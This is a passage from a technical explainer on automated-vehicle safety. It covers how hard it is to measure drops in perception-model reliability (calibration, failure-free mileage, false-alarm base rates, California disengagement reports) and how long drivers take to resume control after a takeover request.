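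With so little notice, the car should start slowing down without waiting for the driver to respond. In Tempe, if a monitor had reacted to the changing labels 2.6 seconds before impact, the car would have had about 48 metres left. Within Uber's braking limits, it needed about 42 metres to stop. It could have stopped in time by braking immediately, but not after waiting a second for the operator to look up.

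## Why is a drop in model reliability hard to measure?

Researchers testing model monitors could count errors because they already had the right answer for every image. A car on the road has only the model's output, so most errors go unrecorded. To find out whether a model has become less reliable, engineers have to estimate a small probability of error from incomplete records, and that probability changes with the weather, the route and the software.

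### Reliability under stated conditions

A model's reliability is the probability that it gives an acceptable output for an input drawn from stated conditions. Larwood and colleagues define accuracy in much the same way. The probability of error, $p$, is one minus the reliability. If $w_k$ is the share of driving that takes place in conditions $k$, and $p_k$ is the probability of error in those conditions, then

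$$p = \sum_k w_k\,p_k.$$

Suppose a model makes a dangerous error in 1 of every 10,000 traffic scenarios on dry roads and 1 of every 1,000 in rain. If 10% of the driving is in rain, the overall error probability is 0.019%. In a month when 40% of the driving is in rain, it is 0.046%. If the authority approved the system for an error probability of 0.03%, the model's reliability has fallen below the approved level that month, even though the model is the same and the rain never exceeded the ODD's limit.

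In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) define the probability of failure per scenario by weighting each scenario by how often it occurs. They point out that an operational design domain lists the permitted conditions without giving their frequencies. A manufacturer that knows how its model performs in every kind of weather still needs to know how often its customers will encounter each kind.

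Engineers also have to decide what counts as one trial. A tracking system may keep following a pedestrian despite several missed detections, so an error rate of 1% per image could be harmless, but 1% per pedestrian would be far too high. A claim that a model is "99.9% reliable" means little without the unit and the conditions.

### Nobody marks the answers on the road

A safety monitor can repeatedly decide whether to allow a car's planned path or intervene. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes how an engineer could label these decisions afterwards. If the monitor allows the path, later recordings often show whether that was the right decision, because the car either gets into danger or doesn't. If the monitor intervenes, the car brakes and the engineer never sees what would have happened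 otherwise, so a safe outcome does not show that the braking was necessary.

The engineer then has to reconstruct the missing outcome from the recorded data by simulating both the car and the reactions of other road users. Salako and Muhammad caution that the answer depends on the simulation and may not be definitive. In their own calculations, they assume that the labels are correct. The same difficulty arises when a driver grabs the wheel and nothing bad happens, because the engineer cannot tell from the recording whether the car would have coped.

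Correct labels can still omit details an assessor needs, such as the type of failure. Salako and Muhammad give an invented example in which a monitor makes 50,000 decisions, all correct except for two false alarms and two missed hazards. If the log lists only "four failures", an assessor can still calculate the error rate, 0.008%, but cannot rule out that all four were missed hazards.

This loss of detail can make even an assessor who reasons cautiously overconfident. In one of their scenarios, a monitor fails once after a long faultless run. Under one set of prior assumptions, an assessor who knows whether the failure was a false alarm or a missed hazard can never regain the required confidence, however long the monitor then runs without failing. An assessor who knows only that the monitor failed regains it after a finite number of correct decisions. Assuming a minimum rate for each type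 of failure avoids the extreme result of never regaining confidence, but the assessor needs evidence to justify those minimums.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

A novelty score can be computed without labels, but the number of unfamiliar inputs it finds can differ from the number of errors the model makes. These invented figures for 10,000 images illustrate the difference.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
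|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar images | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Familiar images | 9,850 | 50 | 9,900 |

The model is wrong on 20% of unfamiliar images and about 0.5% of familiar ones, so novelty is good evidence that the model may be wrong about a given image. But a perfect novelty detector would miss 50 of the 70 errors, because they occur on familiar images, and 80 of its 100 alarms would be for images the model had handled correctly. If the number of unfamiliar images doubled, errors would rise by only about 28%. The connection between novelty and error was weaker still in the runway experiment, where the model did almost as badly inside the ODD as outside it.

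A model can also get much worse without much change in its internal features. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 pretrained networks on satellite and aerial images degraded by simulated cloud and other effects. Networks pretrained on satellite and aerial images showed less movement in their features than networks pretrained on general photographs, but they lost just as much of the information needed for the task. A monitor that measures how far features have moved could therefore show a smaller change in an equally damaged model. This is an inference, because the study did not test such a monitor.

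### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the outputs to which it gives 80% confidence are correct. Researchers usually measure departures from this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort $n$ predictions into groups by confidence and compare each group's accuracy with its average confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|.$$

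Suppose a model makes 600 predictions with an average confidence of 95%, and 93% of them are correct. It makes another 400 with an average confidence of 70%, and 60% of those are correct. The ECE is $0.6 \times 0.02 + 0.4 \times 0.10 = 0.052$, or about five percentage points.

After training, engineers can often reduce this error with temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one constant before the softmax. Dividing the trailer's logits of 4, 1 and 0 by 2 lowers the confidence in "car" from 94% to 74%. Engineers choose the constant using labelled data, so it suits the conditions in which they collected that data.

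In the best-known test of other conditions, Ovadia and colleagues (2019) examined how reliable models' confidence remained as their inputs changed. According to *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026), they found that calibration got worse even where models kept some of their accuracy. Lehmann and colleagues report that the 2019 work also showed that temperature scaling often fails after even a moderate change in inputs.

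Lehmann and colleagues' own results show how large the effect can be. These are average calibration errors on two sets of colour images.

| Networks pretrained on | ECE, clean images | ECE, heavy simulated cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite or aerial images | 0.023 | 0.44 |
| General photographs | 0.024 | 0.25 |

On clean images, the two groups look equally trustworthy. Across the study's classification tests, accuracy fell to 15% on average under the heaviest cloud, yet a rule meant to reject low-confidence answers still accepted nearly all the models' answers. Low accuracy is expected because thick cloud can hide the ground completely, but it is worrying that the models stayed confident. Temperature scaling and ensembles could not fix the calibration. A method based on Gaussian processes roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

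A change of image style can have an even larger effect. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), uncorrected models trained on photographs had calibration errors above 55% on sketches. The paper's proposed correction often reduced these errors to below 15%. It is designed for cases where the inputs change but the right answer for a given input does not.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), however, reports that current models tend to be underconfident and that their calibration error falls as image corruption increases, while older models become extremely overconfident. Calibration error can fall even when a model becomes less accurate. Suppose a model has 70% confidence and 85% accuracy on clean images, and corruption lowers its accuracy to 72% while its confidence stays the same. Its calibration error drops from 15 points to 2, so an engineer who watched only that number would think the model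 had improved, although it now makes almost twice as many mistakes.

### How many failure-free miles are enough?

Manufacturers could set confidence aside and count failures directly. For serious harm, this takes an enormous amount of driving. If each trial fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that remains plausible at the 95% confidence level is the one at which such a clean run would have a 5% chance:

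$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on a failure rate at about $3/n$ after $n$ independent trials without a failure. A model that correctly handles 3,000 independent test images could still fail on one in a thousand.

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, applied this reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety*. They treated each mile as a trial. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so an automated car would need

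$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 1.09\times10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million}$$

miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock also calculated the mileage for less serious events and for more demanding claims, all at 95% confidence.

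| Claim | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than this, with no failures in testing | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below human drivers' (with 80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row also requires the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. The benchmark set by human drivers changes over time too. It was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, and *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits* (Kalra, 2017) gives 1.12 for 2015.

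Fleets have grown since then, but they still haven't driven enough miles to show whether their death rate is lower than that of human drivers. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. Even if nobody had died over those miles, the upper bound on the death rate would be about 4.9 per 100 million miles, more than four times the human rate. The same mileage is informative about injuries and crashes.

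California's new permit rules require a light vehicle to cover only 50,000 miles with a test driver before its manufacturer can get a driverless permit. If it had no crashes in that distance, the upper bound on its crash rate would be 6,000 per 100 million miles, over 30 times the rate of reported human crashes. The mileage can reveal gross faults, but the case for safety has to rest mainly on other evidence.

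Detecting a drop in reliability requires two such measurements, one before and one after. In the earlier example, a fleet of 10,000 cars makes about ten dangerous errors a year. If the manufacturer investigates whenever there are 16 or more in a year, chance alone will trigger an investigation in about 5% of years. If the error rate doubles, the manufacturer will detect the change about 84% of the time, but only after a year of driving with the worse model. Both percentages hold only if the manufacturer finds out about every error.

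### Why new software or conditions restart the count

The mileage calculation assumes that every mile tests the same system in the same conditions. A software update breaks this assumption, because the new version may fail where the old one succeeded. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that testing for a reliability claim "must be performed using the same version of the software". Kalra and Paddock's fleet of 100 cars would cover about 1.8 million miles in a month. If the manufacturer updated the software monthly, the fleet could complete the failure-free test for crashes on each version, but not the longer tests for injuries or deaths.

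A new city or season has a similar effect. Discarding all the earlier evidence seems wasteful, especially if the new conditions are easier. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much of it an assessor can keep. In the paper's example, a car has driven through 1,000 winter scenarios without failing, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. The winter record then replaces only about 120 summer scenarios. More winter driving adds less and less, because it cannot remove the 10% chance that summer is more dangerous.

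That example moves from harder conditions to easier ones. If the car had a clean record in summer, an assessor would have no comparable reason to believe it would be at least as safe in winter. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues keep the car's software fixed and leave the effect of updates to future work.

The rule of three also requires independent trials. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines claims about automated cars when an assessor doubts that the trials are independent. Five minutes of video at ten frames per second contain 3,000 frames. If the frames were independent, a run with no errors would put the error rate below 0.1%. But if each ten-second stretch shows essentially the same scene, the video contains only 30 independent trials, and the bound rises to about 10%.

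Whole fleets can also fail together. When a power cut in December 2025 knocked out San Francisco's traffic signals, Waymo vehicles stopped on the roads. An analyst who counted each stop as a separate failure would mistake one unusual situation for many. The miles the cars had driven without failure before then were also of little use for predicting what they would do in a blackout.

### Why most alarms are false

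Suppose that one second in 10,000 is truly unfamiliar to a model. A monitor catches 80% of such seconds and gives a false alarm on 5% of ordinary ones. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so on average it contains 0.36 unfamiliar seconds, of which the monitor catches 0.29. It also gives about 180 false alarms. The share of alarms that are genuine is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.0001}{0.8 \times 0.0001 + 0.05 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.0016,$$

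or 0.16%. There are about 625 false alarms for each genuine one.

This monitor could look excellent in a laboratory. If its scores for familiar and unfamiliar seconds follow normal distributions with the same spread, these two rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.96. Salako and Muhammad warn that AUROC can mislead when one class is much rarer than the other. AUROC does not depend on how common each class is, and on the road familiar seconds outnumber unfamiliar ones 10,000 to one.

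Catching every unfamiliar second would raise the share of alarms that are genuine to only 0.2%. To make half of the alarms genuine, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.008%. Such a low rate is hard to measure because false alarms would be so rare. By the rule of three, it takes about 37,500 independent ordinary seconds without a false alarm to show that the rate is no higher than 0.008%.

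A driver experiences interruptions, however, and each may last many seconds. Suppose truly unfamiliar situations last five seconds each, so one occurs about every 14 hours. The effect of waiting for three consecutive seconds of alarm then depends on whether the false alarms are scattered or come in bursts.

| Alarm rule and pattern | False interruptions per hour | Genuine share |
|---|---|---|
| Every alarm second counts | 180 | 0.16% |
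| One interruption per burst; false alarms come in 20-second bursts | 9 | About 0.6% |
| Three alarm seconds in a row; seconds are independent | 0.4 | About 11% |
| Three alarm seconds in a row; false alarms come in 20-second bursts | 9 | About 0.6% |

The rows with bursts assume that the monitor detects 80% of unfamiliar situations as a whole. If its results are instead independent from one second to the next, the three-second rule detects about 72% of them.

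Grouping the alarms spares the driver many interruptions. The three-second rule helps a great deal if false alarms are scattered at random, but it does not help with a burst caused by, say, low sun on a wet road. Engineers need recordings of continuous driving to predict how a persistence rule will perform, because a test set of unrelated images cannot show how long false alarms last.

Even when an alarm correctly flags an unfamiliar scene, the model may still handle that scene correctly. If it does so for half of the unfamiliar scenes that the monitor catches, only about 0.08% of single-second alarms involve both an unfamiliar scene and a mistake, half the earlier figure.

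False alarms can be dangerous. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car in California hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds of its ADS shutting down. According to the California State Assembly's background paper, federal investigators found that a diagnostic check could flag a harmless rounding difference as a mismatch in the car's position. In this case the check was faulty, and the shutdown it triggered left the car without a driver.

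### California's disengagement reports

Takeovers by test drivers look like a convenient record of model errors, because a trained person judged each situation at the time. From 2014, California required companies testing automated vehicles to report these "disengagements" when the technology failed or when safe operation required the test driver to take control at once.

Takeover counts depend on much more than the model. Suppose two companies test identical cars that each make one serious mistake every 10,000 miles. One company tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, which happens once every 1,000 miles. The other tells its drivers to wait until danger is clear. The cautious company records about 11 takeovers per 10,000 miles and the other records one. The cautious company looks much worse, though its cars are equally reliable and its testing is probably safer. A company's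 count can also fall because it tests on quiet suburban roads or because its drivers have grown complacent.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) acknowledged in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), which covers more than 9 million test miles, that the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The reports also left out driving under deployment permits, so they did not include Waymo's commercial service.

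In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) modelled the trend in Waymo's disengagements over 51 months of testing, during which the company kept updating its software. Studying one company avoids differences between companies, but that company may still change its routes or its instructions to drivers.

California dropped disengagement reports on 28 April 2026. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies had argued for the change, and they now report crashes and other information.

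| Event or quantity | What companies report | Permits covered |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over in response to a failure that prevents the system from driving reliably | Testing and deployment |
| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in a live traffic lane and a person has to retrieve or drive it | Testing and deployment |
| Hard braking | Speed falls by at least 3 m/s, with braking above 5 m/s² for half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more | Testing only |
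| Distance | Total miles travelled | Testing and deployment |

The new rules remove many precautionary takeovers from the count, so companies have less reason to discourage caution. But two companies could still report identical events differently, because they must now judge whether the system failed. A failure includes a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from driving reliably. If a test driver takes over because the model has misidentified a trailer, one company could call the error a degradation, while another could decide that the system was working normally and had made one mistake.

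The hard-braking reports are more objective, and companies have to name the type of object that triggered the braking. A regulator could use them to look for cars that brake for shadows. But a car that fails to detect a cyclist doesn't brake, so the most dangerous errors may not appear in the reports.

### Ways of working around the problem

In delayed labelling, engineers review recordings later and decide what the right output would have been. In a large US trial of connected vehicles described by Salako and Muhammad, researchers used video and vehicle data to distinguish valid alerts, false alerts, missed alerts and cases where the system correctly gave no alert. This method assumes that the recording contains enough information to determine the right output, and that reviewers also check moments without an alert. If the model errs in one moment out of 10,000, a random sample of 1,000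 moments has a 90% chance of containing no errors. Reviewers will find more errors if they select suspicious moments, but they must then correct for that selection when calculating an error rate.

**Estimating accuracy without labels.** The simplest method uses the model's average confidence. Suppose a model had 92% confidence and 90% accuracy in testing. If its confidence averages 85% in a new city, an engineer might subtract the same two-point gap and estimate 83% accuracy. That estimate is right only if the gap has stayed the same. If the gap has widened to 20 points, the true accuracy is 65%. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* reports that Guillory and colleagues found confidence-based estimators get worse under natural changes in the data. Under Lehmann and colleagues' simulated cloud, an estimate from average confidence could have been up to 44 percentage points too high.

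No method that uses only a model's inputs and outputs can detect every change. If a city gives an existing road marking a new meaning, the images stay the same while the right answers change. Detecting this change requires a label or some other outside information.

A manufacturer can track leading indicators, which are frequent events that tend to precede rare harm, such as hard braking or narrow gaps to other vehicles. Loba and colleagues describe safety performance indicators as a known way to monitor whether the claims in a safety case still hold. Frequent events give faster answers. In Kalra and Paddock's calculation, the failure-free test for crashes takes about 1/170 as much driving as the one for deaths. But this method assumes that the relationship between the indicator and the harm is stable. An update that made a car brake more gently would reduce hard-braking events even if the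 car also detected fewer pedestrians. And 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported in California from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions, according to a study cited by the State Assembly, so the total number of crashes may be a poor measure of the risk to pedestrians.

In simulation, engineers can repeat dangerous scenarios thousands of times with known right answers. But they have to assume that simulated sensor data affect the model as real data would, and that the simulated scenarios occur as often as they would in reality. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues argue that covering many scenarios does not by itself show how much risk remains, and that testers have no sound rule for when to stop. They cite a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of the faults would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. A simulation could uncover many such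 faults without making the product much safer, while random driving tends to expose the faults that customers will encounter. Simulation is better for comparing two software versions on the same known hazards than for estimating how often either will fail on the road.

In shadow operation, a new model processes live sensor data while a person or an older system drives the car. The model's output does not affect the car, so later observations can show whether it predicted other vehicles' movements correctly. This avoids part of the labelling problem, but evaluating a planned manoeuvre that the car never performed still requires simulation. The method also assumes that the new model would get into the same situations as whoever is driving. A cautious human might slow down well before a junction and avoid a difficult decision that the model would have faced at its own speed. Disagreements between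 the model and the human are useful for finding cases to review, but the human may be the one who is wrong.

Conformal prediction's statistical guarantees assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration examples. Conservative Bayesian inference, used by Salako and Muhammad and by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, assumes less about the evidence an assessor had before testing. The assessor states a few beliefs, such as 90% confidence that the model meets its target, then calculates the lowest confidence those beliefs allow, given the test results.

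This can greatly reduce the mileage a manufacturer needs. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* suggests that it could make road testing feasible if people already have relatively high confidence in the vehicle. That confidence has to come from design reviews, component tests and experience with similar systems, and an assessor who starts with too much of it will overestimate the vehicle's reliability. The calculation also needs correctly labelled outcomes from conditions like those in which the car will drive, so it cannot measure the model's reliability at the moment the car meets unexpected fog.

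## Can a person take over in time?

When a car meets unexpected fog, a person may have to take over within seconds. The driver of a Level 3 car could be reading or watching a film when the takeover request arrives. The time budget is the time between that request and the moment the driver must be in control. It has to be long enough for the driver to respond and to work out what is happening on the road.

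### From the alarm to stable control

Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues write in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* that resuming control involves several mental and physical stages, beginning with a look back at the road and a scan of the scene.

| Step | What the driver does | What the car can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Hears, sees or feels the request | Nothing directly |
| Look up | Moves their eyes from the film to the road | Gaze direction, with a camera |
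| Understand | Finds the hazard and predicts what nearby traffic will do | Very little |
| Get into position | Puts down the phone and reaches for the wheel and pedals | Touch and pressure |
| Act | Steers or brakes deliberately | Steering angle and pedal position |
| Stabilise | Settles at a suitable speed and position in the lane | Swerving, harsh braking, lane position |

The steps overlap, since a driver can reach for the wheel while still looking for the hazard.

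Takeover time runs from the request to the start of manual driving, but researchers disagree about when manual driving starts. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) found that some researchers measure until the driver is physically ready to control the car, while others measure until the first deliberate input, often defined as turning the wheel by more than 2° or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. Liang and colleagues prefer the deliberate input, citing evidence that the time drivers take to get physically ready varies little between situations, perhaps because it is mostly reflex.

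A hand on the wheel shows that the driver has reacted, but not that they have understood the scene. Under Regulation No. 157, putting a hand on the wheel can still end a takeover request if the driver seems attentive.

Control may remain unsteady even after the driver's first deliberate input. Schwarz cites data indicating that a driver may need about 15 seconds to resume control of a highly automated car and as long as 40 seconds to steady it fully. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 540 metres in 15 seconds and 1.4 kilometres in 40.

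Takeover quality is how well the person drives during this period. Researchers may measure the hardest braking, the sharpest steering or how close the car came to a collision. A faster takeover can be lower in quality. A driver who checks the mirror and changes lane after four seconds may be much safer than one who wrenches the wheel after 1.5 seconds.

### What 129 studies found

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest synthesis of takeover times. It covers 129 studies in which a total of 4,556 participants took over from automation at Level 2 or above after a request or a critical event. These studies yielded 520 average takeover times, one for each experimental condition.

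Those averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment in which the takeover request counted down from 60 seconds, so participants had no reason to hurry.

To find out what affects takeover time, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same study.

| Condition | Average effect on mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget | 1.35 s slower |
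| Using a handheld device | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | 1.19 s slower |
| A visual task without a handheld device, compared with no task | 0.29 s slower |
| A takeover request, compared with none | 0.58 s faster |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 s faster |
| A sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal alone | 1.41 s faster |

The results for closed eyes and for the type of signal rest on five or fewer studies each.

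Zhang and colleagues suggest that drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seating position before taking over, so a longer time budget probably doesn't make people less able to respond. An average takeover time from an emergency is therefore a poor guide to how long people take when they can choose, and people who were slow on average in a relaxed test may have been able to take over faster.

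Handheld devices seem to slow takeover largely for physical reasons. Zhang and colleagues found that moving the arms from the other task to the controls took longer than perceiving and processing the request. They recommend banning handheld activities wherever an urgent takeover is possible, and suggest a mounted display as a safer option.

Age had no consistent effect across the studies, even though some compared people in their twenties with people around 70. Older drivers may compensate for slower reactions by being more cautious or less absorbed in other tasks.

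The averages also leave out people who never responded. If 19 drivers take over after three seconds on average and a 20th never responds, the reported mean is still three seconds, but the 20th driver is the most likely to crash. Zhang and colleagues say their analysis cannot establish a safe time budget.

### Taking over without an emergency

Most experiments give drivers an urgent problem, such as a crashed vehicle in their lane, but a planned exit, such as leaving the motorway, is more routine. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 people in a driving simulator either to monitor the automation or to read a newspaper, and then to resume control when prompted. Without time pressure, they took much longer than drivers in earlier published experiments. Takeovers were slower and varied more in duration after reading than after monitoring.

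Takeover times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's account of the same experiment, *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Stanton advised designers to accommodate the full range of times, not just the mean or median. Eriksson warned that a lead time of around seven seconds, borrowed from research on emergencies, could make routine takeovers more dangerous. A rushed driver might swerve or brake harshly, which is acceptable when avoiding a crash but hazardous when nothing is wrong.

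### Simulators and real roads

*Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) compared simulator results with takeovers on public motorways. Twelve people drove a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on the M40 and M42 in England and were asked to take over or hand back control every 30 to 45 seconds. The simulator data seem to come from the experiment with the newspaper, since the number of drivers, their ages and the range of times match.

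| Time to resume control | Simulator | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 1.97 s | 1.21 s |
| Median | 4.56 s | 3.08 s |
| Interquartile range (spread of the middle half) | 1.63 s | 1.16 s |
| Slowest | 25.75 s | 15.41 s |

Drivers took over faster on the road than in the simulator, but the two groups had different tasks. Simulator drivers had to press a touchscreen button to switch off the automation, whereas Tesla drivers could brake, steer or push a stalk. The Tesla drivers had also completed extra training, knew they were responsible for the car and had a safety driver beside them, so their median of about three seconds is not a good estimate for someone engrossed in a film.

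Eriksson and colleagues also report strong correlations between simulator and road times, but they sorted each set of times from fastest to slowest before correlating them. Any two lists sorted this way rise together, so this result suggests that the distributions have similar shapes but doesn't show that a person who is slow in a simulator will be slow on the road.

Professional test drivers respond faster still. Liang and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers, whose mean times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. They calculate an overall mean of 1.14 seconds. Google reported a mean of 0.84 seconds for its test drivers. Test drivers' job was to watch for failures, so these times show how quickly an attentive professional can respond.

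Simulators let researchers expose many people to the same hazard without hurting anyone, which explains why only five of Zhang and colleagues' 129 studies used a real car. But participants know that they are in an experiment and cannot be injured. They may also benefit from practice, since most of the studies tested the same people in several conditions, and a second takeover was about a second faster than the first. A car owner might go months without a takeover request and then receive one at 130 km/h.

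Zhang and colleagues think simulators may still show the correct direction of an effect, for instance that handheld devices slow people down, even if the measured times do not carry over to the road. But a regulator choosing a time budget needs times that do carry over.

### How much time is enough?

Liang and colleagues call the time left after the driver takes control the "takeover buffer". It equals the time budget $B$ minus the takeover time $T$, so a negative value means that the driver was too late. Their review includes an experiment in which Wu and colleagues tested four time budgets with cars travelling at 60 km/h.

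| Time budget | Mean takeover time | Mean buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 2.07 s | 0.93 s |
| 7 s | 2.98 s | 4.02 s |
| 11 s | 3.47 s | 7.53 s |
| 15 s | 3.08 s | 11.92 s |

Drivers used only a little of the extra time before acting, which left the rest for steadying the car. Wu and colleagues recommended 15 seconds. Recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds across the studies that Liang and colleagues tabulate. Experiments commonly use seven seconds, although researchers who ran an early test of that interval noted that drivers still had low awareness of the situation.

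The recommendations differ partly because researchers have different goals. Wan and Wu judged ten seconds acceptable after weighing safety against efficiency. Yin and Pan asked older people how the takeover felt and found they preferred 45 seconds to 15.

A mean buffer can also hide drivers who are late. Takeover times are skewed, with a long tail of slow responses. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times follow a log-normal distribution, a common choice for skewed data, the share of drivers slower than a budget $B$ is

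$$P(T>B)=1-\Phi\left(\frac{\ln B-\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\mu = 1.38$ and $\sigma = 0.41$ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of takeover time.

| Time budget | Share of drivers too late | Late takeovers per 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 4.33 s (the mean) | 42% | About 4,200 |
| 7 s | 8% | About 830 |
| 10 s | 1.2% | About 120 |
| 15 s | 0.06% | About 6 |

On these assumptions, about one driver in 80 would still not have acted after the ten seconds that Regulation No. 157 sets as the minimum wait. Some of them would have acted faster in an emergency, because the experiment involved little urgency. But a small experiment provides little information about the slowest driver in 10,000, and the curve doesn't apply to drivers who are asleep. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with a longer mean takeover time usually also had a larger spread (a correlation of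 0.82), so whatever slows the average driver probably delays the slowest drivers even more.

Liang and colleagues favour adaptive time budgets, which would give drivers more time when they are distracted or the situation is complicated. But the car can't always provide that time. A fog bank 200 metres ahead is 5.5 seconds away at 130 km/h and 12 seconds away at 60 km/h. To give the driver longer, the car has to detect the fog earlier or slow down.

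### Long waits, false alarms and missing requests

People who watch for rare events tend to lose concentration. This is a particular problem for Level 2 drivers and for test operators such as the one in Uber's car in Tempe, because they supervise a system but seldom have to intervene. A Level 3 driver doesn't have to supervise, so will know less about the surrounding traffic when a takeover request arrives. As the automation improves, these requests become rarer and drivers get less practice at taking over.

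The experiments provide little evidence about long waits. Drivers who receive a prompt every 30 to 45 seconds have no time to become bored. Zhang and colleagues expected drowsiness and the duration of automated driving to matter, but could not analyse either because many studies had not documented them. Drivers may need longer to take over if they are tired or stressed, or have spent a long time on another task, according to Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues in *Considering human/machine interactions*.

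They also warn that frequent alarms can startle drivers and increase their stress. A driver who has received many pointless requests may wait to see whether the next one is real, or ignore it. This is a serious obstacle to using a model monitor to request takeovers, because almost all of its alarms can be false when real failures are rare.

Liang and colleagues cite a finding that drivers may mistake a very early takeover request for a false alarm because they can't yet see a problem. A forecast of heavy rain could give several minutes' notice, but the driver might look at a dry windscreen and return to their film. The same could happen if the car misidentifies a trailer on a clear day, because the driver can easily recognise the trailer and may never see anything unusual. A short reason, such as "heavy rain in three minutes", could help in the first case. A model error is harder to explain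 because the monitor may have detected only an unusual pattern of internal values.

When the car fails to detect an ODD exit, it issues no takeover request. Zhang and colleagues' within-study comparisons suggest that drivers take an average of 0.58 seconds longer to take over without a request, but this underestimates the danger because participants in those conditions had a visible event to respond to, such as a car braking ahead. A driver watching a film may not look up, and if they never respond, their time does not enter the average.

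Averages across different studies follow the opposite pattern, with a mean takeover time of 2.40 seconds without a request and 2.75 seconds with one. This doesn't show that requests slow people down, because studies without a request more often involved Level 2 systems, whose drivers were already supposed to be watching the road.

Drivers get even less help when the automation fails abruptly. In *Tunneled In* (2017), Mok, Johns and colleagues had 30 people play a game on a tablet in a driving simulator, then cut off the automation two, five or eight seconds before a curve. They concluded that drivers actively engaged in another task need more time to take back control.

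### Predicting whether the driver is ready

A car could check whether its driver is ready before a takeover is needed. Cameras and sensors can show that a person is in the seat with their eyes open, but this is weak evidence that they could take over well.

DeepTake, a system by Pakdamanian and colleagues, uses a neural network to predict whether a driver will respond to a takeover request, how quickly, and how well. Its inputs are vehicle data, physiological measurements of the driver, a survey completed before the drive, and information about what the driver is doing. The researchers trained it on data from an experiment in which drivers met unexpected incidents on a four-lane rural highway.

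In DeepTake, takeover time ends when the driver presses two buttons on the steering wheel, so the model predicts when the driver will signal that they are taking over, which may be before they deliberately steer or brake. Takeover quality depends on how far the car moves sideways while avoiding an obstacle in its lane.

| Sideways movement | Quality label | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 3.5 m | Low | The car stays in the blocked lane |
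| 3.5 to 7 m | High | The car moves over by about one lane |
| More than 7 m, up to 10 m | Medium | The car avoids the obstacle but moves too far |

These labels suit takeovers where the lane is blocked. But in fog on an open road, the driver should slow down and stay in lane, so a good takeover would score poorly on the same scale.

Pakdamanian and colleagues report that earlier systems predicted takeover time or quality with an accuracy of 61% to 79%, which they consider too low for practical use. Even a much higher accuracy could be misleading. Suppose 950 of 1,000 drivers respond to a request. A system that always predicts a response is 95% accurate but identifies none of the 50 who don't respond. A system that is right about 95% of each group has the same accuracy, but it could protect unresponsive drivers because it identifies about 48 of the 50. It also wrongly flags about 48 of the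 other 950.

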